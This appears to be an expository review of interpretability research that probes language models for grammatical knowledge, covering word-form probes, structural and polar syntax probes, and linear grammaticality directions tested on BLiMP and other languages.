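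But low selectivity is also weak evidence that it doesn't. The real task is easier than the control task only when a lexeme has several forms, because the probe can then use what the forms have in common. The Chinese data have 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so the two tasks are almost identical, and selectivity was almost zero. Russian has nearly three forms per lexeme, and selectivity there reached 0.22. Turkish also has about three, but its selectivity was near zero in most models, so the number of forms isn't the whole explanation. A sharper test would train the probe on "walk" and "walks" and test it on "walked".

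The fall in lexeme accuracy with depth is also hard to interpret because, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, the English data contain 7,848 lexemes but only eight inflection classes. If later layers slightly blur all distinctions between words, a probe choosing among thousands of lexemes will lose much more accuracy than one choosing among eight classes. Models may well discard word identity in later layers, but the difficulty of the lexeme task could account for part of the gap.

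### The same categories in different languages

A probe for number trained on one language might depend on spelling, such as the English "-s". Arabic and Russian plurals do not use that ending, so a direction that tracks plurals in all three languages can't depend on how any one of them spells the plural. English labels also can't teach a probe which Arabic words are plural, so success in a new language is harder to attribute to the probe's training. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested transfer between languages for negation and found that probes trained in one of four languages were highly accurate in most of the others.

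In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared components of the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and try to interpret each one from the text that activates it.

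They studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. For each of these languages and each grammatical category it marks, such as number, gender or tense, they summed the layer-16 activations over a sentence and trained a logistic regression probe on the total. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the probe. The estimate is roughly the slope of the probe's output with respect to the feature, multiplied by the change in the feature between two contrasting inputs. They kept the 32 most influential features for each language and category.

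These sets overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the sets. For two languages, a 50% overlap means that about 21 of the 32 features are shared. Two random sets of 32 from a dictionary of about 33,000 would almost never share even one. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was similar in the two models, so it does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

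They then removed features and scored the probes again. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Removing the features specific to one language lowered accuracy much less.

These ablations show that the probes depend on shared features, but the result partly follows from how the features were chosen. Brinkmann and colleagues selected features for their influence on the probes, so removing them was bound to lower the probes' accuracy. They also ranked the most widely shared quarter partly by strength of influence, which makes the small difference between 61% and 64% less surprising. The ablations measured the accuracy of the probes, not of the model. Brinkmann and colleagues mention that some features with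 a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model generated.

The features also overlap across categories. On average, the shared features for two different grammatical values overlapped by 13.9%, and those for singular and masculine by 40.6%. Many languages mark number and gender with a single ending or pronoun, so some overlap is natural. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, found similar overlap between parts of speech in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. When they subtracted the mean activation of auxiliaries such as "has" from the activations of verbs, a probe's accuracy on verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the verb mean from auxiliaries lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. A multilingual model had similar patterns in English, Greek and Italian.

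In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) searched for a single direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are", in one language, then tested it in others. They chose this method over sparse autoencoders partly because sparse autoencoders give different features from one training run to the next. Across 15 languages and four models, the directions transferred better than controls did, and also worked with verbs that had not been used to find them. The directions are therefore unlikely to be merely matching words with their translations.

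Directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar, but *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such patterns. It describes agreement probes on the multilingual model XGLM 1.7B that did no better than guessing in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, even when trained in the same language, so they could not be expected to work in other languages. Excluding these four languages from the set of 17 halved the share of the variation in transfer that grammatical distance explained. Boguraev and colleagues fitted their directions only on sentences that the model handled correctly, which reduces the problem.

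The sharing also depends on whether a language marks the category at all. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) mattered for choosing verb forms in 29 languages. These heads were more similar among languages that change the verb to match its subject than among languages that don't. English changes the verb only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks", and in those cases the heads for English were closer to those for the first group. The prompts asked for conjugations outright, so ordinary sentences might give a different result.

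### Plural as a mark, singular as its absence

A probe that separates singular from plural treats them as two ends of a scale, but a model may store them differently. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders on Pythia 70M, a very small model, and found that removing its plural features made it continue a plural subject with a singular verb. Removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they got similar results with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

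A linear probe can't show whether only plural nouns change the activation or both singular and plural nouns do. Suppose a plural noun adds a vector v to the activation and a singular noun adds nothing. If plurals instead added half of v and singulars subtracted half of v, every activation would shift by the same amount, and the probe's constant term would absorb the shift. The probe would have the same weights and accuracy either way.

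Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia 70M affect the verb. A probe for number could therefore score well by reading a feature that doesn't affect the model's choice between "is" and "are".

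## Recovering the tree structure of a sentence

To choose the verb form in "the keys to the cabinet rattle", a model needs to identify the subject as well as the number of each noun. The subject is "keys", four words before the verb, even though "cabinet" is right next to it. The sentence's grammatical structure, rather than word order alone, determines which noun is the subject.

Linguists often describe this structure as a dependency tree. Every word except the root depends on another word, its head, and a link joins the two. Here the root is "rattle". "Keys" depends on "rattle" as its subject, "cabinet" depends on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinet". (Some annotation schemes put "to" between "keys" and "cabinet" instead.) The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, so "keys" is one link from "rattle", "cabinet" is two and "to" is three.

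Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, prove that the distances between words and the tree determine each other, leaving aside the direction and type of each link. Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, and the distance between any two words is the number of links between them in the tree. A probe that correctly predicted the distance between every pair of words would therefore recover the tree.

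### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built a probe on this idea. An ordinary linear probe takes one reading from each activation. The structural probe takes k readings, one for each row of a matrix B, and compares the readings of two words. If the words have activations h_i and h_j, their predicted distance is

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

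The probe subtracts one word's readings from the other's, squares the k differences and adds them up. Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences with known trees, adjusting it step by step to shrink the gap between the predicted and true distances, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. They used the same B for every sentence.

A standard method for turning the predicted distances into a tree joins the closest pair of words first, then keeps adding the shortest remaining link that doesn't close a loop, until every word is connected. The result is the minimum spanning tree. Suppose the probe predicts 1.3 for "dogs" and "chase" in "dogs chase cats", 0.8 for "chase" and "cats", and 1.9 for "dogs" and "cats". The method keeps the first two links and drops the third. This gives the right tree even though none of the predictions is exact, because the method uses only the order of the distances.

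Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance, but did not know why. The three words above, which form a chain with "chase" in the middle, illustrate the reason. If the words are at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the squared distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, the same as their distances in the tree. The two links are at right angles, so the squared distance between the ends is the sum of the squares of the links, by Pythagoras' theorem. The plain distance between the ends is only about 1.41.

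Plain distance could fit this chain if the three words lay on a straight line, but it fails once the tree branches. In "yesterday dogs chased cats", three words depend on the verb, so each is one link from the verb and two from the others. Two words that are each 1 away from the verb can be 2 away from each other only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three words can't all be opposite one another. Squared distances of 1 and 2 are possible, with the verb at the origin and the other words at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

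In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) prove that any tree can be laid out so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. They start at the root and give each link a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. This takes n − 1 dimensions for a tree of n words. Random steps work almost as well, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore build an approximate layout by placing each word near its head, without needing the structure of the whole tree.

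BERT's layout only roughly fits this pattern. After Coenen and colleagues applied the probe's matrix, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on its grammatical type, instead of the ideal 1 for every link. They think these systematic differences suggest that BERT represents something beyond the standard tree.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Their main score is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. They also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

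| Input to the probe | Links recovered (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No probe: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Average of those embeddings, nearby words counting most | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained layer on top of those embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

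Linking each word to the next in a chain recovers almost half of the tree, because so many English links join neighbouring words. The most useful comparison is with an untrained layer, which has the same size as ELMo's layer but random weights. Hewitt and Manning saw that its trees were mostly simple variations on the chain. Training the layer raised the score by 17 points to 77%, so most of that score was available without training.

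A second probe uses the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. With BERT Large, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

Increasing k beyond 64 or 128 did not help, although BERT Large's activations have 1,024 entries. This is roughly what one would expect from the geometry, since an exact layout for a 65-word sentence takes 64 dimensions and few sentences are longer.

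### What the training objective changes

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix B and the distance formula but trained B to recover the tree itself instead of fitting all the distances. Their objective compares the total length of the true tree with that of the shortest tree under the current B, and training adjusts B until the true tree is the shortest. On multilingual BERT, this recovered more links than the original probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original probe had the better rank correlation in all nine. A structural probe can therefore score low because its objective does not match the metric, rather than because the activations lack the information.

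The same point complicates a test of whether the tree is linearly decodable at all. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance x = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² with a nonlinear function of it, based on what statisticians call a kernel:

2 − 2e^(−x/2σ²)

Here σ is a constant, and B has as many weights as before. Control tasks don't apply here, because a tree belongs to a whole sentence. The kernel probe recovered more links than the linear one in all six languages tested. The score rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. The kernel probe may do better because its kernel resembles BERT's attention formula.

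That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The kernel distance increases whenever x does, so it ranks pairs of words in the same order, and the minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. The B that White and colleagues found with the kernel would therefore give the same trees with the ordinary squared distance. So a linear B with the higher score exists, but the usual training did not find it.

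This is probably because the kernel distance levels off at 2. White and colleagues point out that this makes training less sensitive to pairs of words that are far apart in the tree and more sensitive to close pairs, which determine where the links go. The rank correlation, which counts all pairs, rose in three languages and fell in the other three, including English.

### Direction and type

The structural probe recovers only part of a dependency tree. "The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have the same pattern of distances around the verb, so the predicted tree doesn't show which animal is the subject.

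Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, looked for this information in angles. For two linked words, the vector B(h_i − h_j) has a direction as well as a length. Their polar probe keeps the old objective for lengths and adds one for directions:

(average over pairs of links) (cos − s)²

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two links' vectors, and s is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if not. The objective pushes all subject links to point in one direction and all object links to point in a perpendicular direction.

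After training, the average vector of each link type is its prototype. Suppose the subject prototype is (1,0), the object prototype is (0,1) and a new link has the vector (0.9, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.98 with the subject prototype and 0.22 with the object prototype, so the probe labels it a subject link. A vector of (−0.9, −0.2) would get the same label, but the other word would be the head.

A probe can't meet both objectives perfectly. In "big red dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same type of link. If the two links had the same direction and length, "big" and "red" would land on the same point. Their predicted distance would be 0 instead of 2, and the spanning tree would wrongly join them. In practice the conflict seems to do little harm, because the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

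The polar probe was much better than the structural probe at telling types of link apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the angle between two links predicts whether they have the same type. The AUC was 95% for the polar probe, 74% for the structural probe and 50%, no better than guessing, for a polar probe on an untrained model. Raw activations with no probe got 80%, more than the structural probe. They suggest that this is because words with the same part of speech cluster together, so the vector from a noun to a verb already has a typical direction. This probably explains some of the polar probe's success too. A link between "the" and a noun is almost always a determiner link, so a probe can identify it from the two parts of speech, with little information about the tree.

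The strictest score counts a link only if its position, type and direction are all correct. On this score, the polar probe did best at layer 16 in all three models, with 70.2% for BERT Large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. The Llama 2 result was almost twice the structural probe's. As with the structural probe, 128 dimensions were enough.

### Invented words

A probe could also find links by using what words mean. In a sentence with "dog", "bone" and "chewed", it is easy to guess the subject without any syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this help by replacing words in test sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They made 1,361 invented words by adding regular endings to plausible English non-words, so that an invented plural noun, for example, could replace a real one without changing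 the tree. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both ordinary sentences and those with invented words.

The probe trained to recover the tree itself found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the links in sentences with invented words, averaged over BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe trained on static word embeddings and word positions, so it had not relied on meaning alone.

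The structural probe's results weakened more on invented words. Its baseline here was a tree that ignores the words and uses the most common links in training sentences of the same length. BERT's rank correlation was 0.078 above this baseline on ordinary sentences and 0.037 above it on invented words. RoBERTa's margin fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

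Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes learned from ordinary text, where meaning is a reliable cue to structure, so their training did not discourage them from using it. A fairer test would also train them on invented words, but there were too few of these. The models themselves may also do worse on unfamiliar words, which they have to piece together from fragments. The result does show that part of the probes' usual score comes from word meaning.

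They add that the task is easier than it sounds. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees when links have no direction or type, and some of these trees are much more common than others. If each link has a direction and one of 36 types, there are over a billion possible trees.

### Long links and intervening nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues investigated which links the probes get wrong. They trained structural and polar probes on ordinary English text, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT Large. They then tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time.

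Distance between words in the sentence affected accuracy most. In "the mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. Moving the verb three words away from its subject lowered accuracy on the subject link by about 40 percentage points.

Accuracy also fell with depth. In ordinary text, the probes were no better than raw activations for links ten levels below the root. Accuracy fell even in artificial sentences such as "the cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where each subject stays next to its verb as depth increases, though it partly recovered at the deepest level. Distance between words had a larger effect than depth. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on "fox protects", the deepest pair, whose words are adjacent. Word predictability made almost no difference.

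An intervening noun causes a different kind of error. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree of n words has only n − 1 links, so the extra link displaced a correct one, often the one between the preposition and its noun. The probe got most of these simple sentences wrong. Errors were more common when both nouns had the same number, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. People also make more errors when another noun intervenes or the verb has the wrong form, but "the mouse by the cat moves" is not hard to understand.

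The problem was milder with BERT Large, whose activation over "mouse" can also reflect the verb that follows.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest four explanations. The first is that the training data are strongly skewed towards links between neighbouring words, so a probe can lower its average error by treating nearness in the sentence as evidence of a link. This would explain the errors on linked words that are far apart or have other nouns between them. To test this, they propose training a probe on artificial sentences with long links to see whether the errors disappear.

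The second possibility is that a model represents syntax on a curved surface in activation space (a nonlinear manifold), which any single matrix B would distort. The errors would then persist even with balanced training data. The kernel probe does not help determine whether this is the case, since it also begins with one matrix.

The third is that the models themselves may get the structure wrong. This seems less likely for the intervening nouns. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT Large on 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "the senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". BERT Large gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 983 pairs. A model could get agreement right without representing the whole tree, but it must have some way to connect the verb with the right noun.

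The last suggestion is that a carefully designed prompt before the sentence might produce activations with more linguistic information.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 types of link separately, in five models from BERT Base to GPT-J 6B. Links to the auxiliary of a passive verb, like "was" in "was seen", were among the easiest to recover, while links between the verbs of two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. These two types are about equally common, so frequency didn't explain the differences.

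In BERT Base, three properties of a link type accounted for 74% of the variance in its score: the average distance between the two words, on a logarithmic scale; the spread of these distances; and the diversity of the heads, measured so that words with similar meanings count as nearly the same word. Link types with more diverse heads were harder to recover, even after accounting for distance, which suggests that the probe relies partly on particular words. The Jabberwocky results also suggest this. Vigneaux and colleagues see this reliance as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax, though it could equally be a limit of the probe.

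### Structure that the labels leave out

These failures leave open how much of the probes' success comes from the trees used to train them. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this with a distinction that the training trees don't contain. They compared questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
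- What did she think he ate?

In "he ate", "him eat" and "him to eat", the pronoun and the verb are one link apart. If the structural probe only reproduced its labels, it should predict the same distance for all three. In all 13 models tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, the predicted distance was shorter for "he ate" than for "him eat" at most layers, and longer for "him to eat". The word "to" could explain the longer distance, but no word separates the pronoun from the verb in either "he ate" or "him eat". The labels can't have taught the probe the difference between those two, so it must come from the activations.

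It is less clear what this reflects. Chen and Chin connect it to phases, which some linguists think are the units in which grammar builds sentences, but this connection requires the extra assumption that words in the same phase have more similar activations. A simpler explanation would be that "he" and "ate" agree with each other.

To test this, Chen and Chin replaced the activation over the main verb with that of another verb, for example replacing the activation for "expect" with the one for "think", while leaving the words of the sentence unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the predicted distances in the directions they expected, for both word pairs they measured and for swaps in both directions. The agreement between the words stayed the same, so it can't explain the shift. The main verb's activation must affect how later layers represent the words that follow, but they did not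 test whether it affects the text the model produces.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles syntax. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The probes' accuracy did not predict how often a model preferred the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair.

### The order in which the layers build the tree

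Someya and colleagues used structural probes to find out which parts of a sentence's tree appear first in the model's layers. They separated the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside smaller phrases. In "the concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" belong to the first group, and the link from "the" to "concert" belongs to the second.

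For each layer, the researchers fitted a probe to a weighted average of the activations up to that layer, and recorded the percentage of links of each kind that it recovered. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much this score improved there. If a score rises from 40% to 70% at layer 1 and to 80% at layer 2, the result is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 1.25. If it rises to only 50% at layer 1 before reaching 80% at layer 2, the result is 1.75, because most of the improvement came at layer 2.

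Someya and colleagues split 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia between training and testing their probes. Both BERT Base and BERT Large built their trees from the bottom up, with links inside phrases appearing in lower layers than links around the main verb. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth. The researchers attribute BERT's order to its use of context on both sides of a word.

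The distance between words could produce much of the same pattern. Links to the main verb, like the one between "caused" and "stir", tend to span more words, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering long links. BERT may be connecting nearby words before distant ones, whatever their place in the tree. Comparing links of equal length would help to separate the effect of distance from that of position in the tree.

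Someya and colleagues also asked whether agreement depends on the layer at which the links between words appear. When BERT Base got the verb form wrong, the links around the main verb had usually appeared in earlier layers than in the sentences it got right, whereas for BERT Large's errors they had appeared in later layers. Someya and colleagues propose that there is a best range of layers for connecting the main verb to its dependents. But the evidence for this is weak, because the two models show opposite patterns and made few errors in 1,000 sentences (16 for BERT Base and 17 for BERT Large).

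## A direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences

In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb agrees with the nearest noun instead of the subject, a mistake people often make. Wang and colleagues point out that this sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a long grammatical one about a cabinet key too rusty to go into its keyhole. A language model learns from text that contains such mistakes, so a good model should give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Any evidence that the model also distinguishes the two sentences by grammar has to come from something other than their probabilities.

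### Likely and grammatical

The standard example of the difference between a grammatical sentence and a likely one is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957. Nobody was likely to say it, but English speakers recognize that it is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not.

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that language models can't make this distinction, because all their judgments of sentences rest on likelihood. He gave GPT-4 the words "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". Katzir accepts that later models may get this example right, but considers the distinction "entirely foreign" to them.

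If a chat model wrongly judges whether a sentence is grammatical, that is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar, because it also has to interpret the question. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a model trained without the word "grammatical" could learn just as much grammar and still be unable to answer. They prefer to compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and they explain when this works.

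In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message m, and on whether the speaker makes an error. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors possible. Then, approximately,

P(correct sentence) = P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(version with one particular error) = P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε/K

The correct sentence is K/ε times as probable as the faulty one, whatever the message, so with ε = 0.01 and K = 10 the ratio is 1,000. If a common message has probability 10⁻⁶ and a rare one 10⁻¹⁰, the correct and faulty versions have probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ for the common message, and about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹³ for the rare one. The correct version is more probable within each pair, but the faulty version of the common message is ten times as probable as the correct version of the rare one. Comparing probabilities within pairs therefore gives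 100% accuracy, while the AUC over all four sentences is 0.75.

Real models behave similarly. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired". When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. For unpaired sentences, the AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability never exceeded 0.75, even after adjusting for length and word frequency.

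Some critics reply that people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues answer that their account predicts that probability will separate unpaired sentences poorly, so poor separation doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. But it does make probability a poor test of whether the model can tell that a single sentence is ungrammatical.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known collection of minimal pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. One pair contrasts "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and another "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. In a sample of the pairs, the majority choice of 20 people matched the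 intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored highest of the four models tested in 2019, at 81.5%.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. The lack of variety is a bigger problem for probes, because a probe trained on part of BLiMP could learn quirks of the templates and use them to classify the rest.

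### Training on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using BLiMP only for testing. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Shuffling turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences unacceptable. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions.

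They did this for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. As a baseline, they used the average log-probability per token. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals where the bounds differ:

| Benchmark | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Accuracy on pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP | AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
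| CoLA (examples from linguistics publications) | AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (sets of related sentences) | AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe's advantage is largest on unpaired sentences, where probability depends most on a sentence's content. On pairs, the probability baseline may be slightly weak. Wang and colleagues used the average per token because it did better than the total, but GPT-2, a much older model, got 81.5% of BLiMP pairs right in 2019 using the total.

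The advantage also varies with the type of error. In all six models, the probe did much better than probability on words like "ever" that need a negative or a question (0.80 to 0.91 on pairs, versus 0.67 to 0.72). Probability did better on reflexive pronouns, as in "Many girls insulted herself", and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a noun that the reader can supply, again in all six models.

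Random insertions and deletions also damage a sentence's meaning, so the probe could have learned to detect anything odd. To check, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than sentence probability on these pairs. It should have done well if it detected oddness in general, so the result suggests that it responds mainly to grammar.

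The probe's scores correlated only moderately with sentence probability, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.47 on BLiMP and CoLA. Giving the probe the sentence's log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance, partly because the activations already contain much of that information. A ridge regression probe on the same layer predicted log-probability from the last token's activations alone, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68.

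Each probe defines one direction, but the model may have more than one direction for grammaticality. Probes limited to 0.01% of the activation entries from all layers, or about ten numbers, still worked well on BLiMP, and even randomly chosen entries gave results above chance. Information about grammaticality seems to be spread widely, so many different weighted sums can recover some of it.

### From English to other languages

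Wang and colleagues then applied the English-trained probes to six other languages without further training. With Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| Language | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | Accuracy on pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Italian | AUC | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
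| Chinese | AUC | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | Accuracy on pairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A probe that had learned only which English words go together could not do this. The clear exception is Dutch pairs, where probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The probe's gains were also much smaller in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, where it beat probability by only 0.01 AUC in Dutch and Italian and tied with it in Japanese.

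Probes trained on other languages did not transfer as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, their AUCs on the remaining languages ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text. But these probes were also trained on each language's own grammaticality benchmark rather than on 50,000 sentences and their damaged copies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

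### One direction for many kinds of error

Random damage is cruder than most errors that linguists study. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, instead trained probes on specific grammatical contrasts and tested whether the probes worked on other contrasts. They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was the difference between the mean activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, taken from the last layer at the final punctuation mark.

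They first fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on each of the 67 BLiMP sets. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia 14M, the lowest rate, and 94.0% for Qwen3 14B, the highest. It succeeded on at least 27 sets for every other model, and generally did better on larger models.

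This is a low standard, since a probe with 56% accuracy could meet it. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% in English. When Li and Kim scored the probes on pairs instead, the probes ranged from 13.4 percentage points worse than sentence probability to 6.9 points better, with the larger models doing best. These results are weaker than those of Wang and colleagues, but the probe was simpler and always used the last layer. Wang and colleagues chose the layer for each model and found that middle layers generally worked best.

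For 40 of the BLiMP sets, annotations mark the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim fitted separate probes to activations just before this word, at the word and at the end of the sentence. Probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences at the word and at the end in all 25 models, but not before the word. More probes succeeded at the end, but those that succeeded at the word were more accurate on average.

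In many pairs, the words before the marked word are the same in both sentences, so the probe couldn't have succeeded any earlier. Other pairs provide a better test. "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought those chair" differ at "that" and "those", but "those" isn't wrong until "chair" follows.

Li and Kim also tested every probe on all 40 sets, which gave 1,600 combinations per model at each position. At the end of the sentence, removing all combinations of two sets from the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Probes were more accurate within their own area, by an average of 6.6 points at the end of the sentence and 14 points at the offending word. Part of what a probe learns is therefore specific to one kind of error, especially at the offending word. The rest can't be a cue such as a missing "-s", because it also works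 for errors unrelated to verb endings.

Transfer between languages depended more on the model. In Llama models, English-trained probes succeeded on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese almost as often as probes trained on the language being tested. In OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, English-trained probes succeeded far less often than same-language probes.

### Probability, plausibility and acceptability

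Grammatical sentences in these sets are more probable on average, so the probes could be detecting probability rather than grammaticality. To test this, Li and Kim built training sets that reversed the relationship. They drew the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth, then tested the probes on a dataset not used for training. A probe that had learned to detect probability would tend to give wrong answers. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. Training sets that made probability an especially good cue also had little effect, with changes between −2.61 and +1.53 points.

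This makes it unlikely that the probes rely on the probability of the whole sentence. But a sentence made of common words can be probable overall and still contain one word that is very surprising in context. The reversed training sets wouldn't prevent a probe from relying on how surprising that word is.

They also trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs have unsuitable subjects or objects, so that even the grammatical ones contain surprising words. Average accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower than on plausible sentences, and 90.2% of the successful combinations remained successful. A probe that responded to any surprising word should have done much worse.

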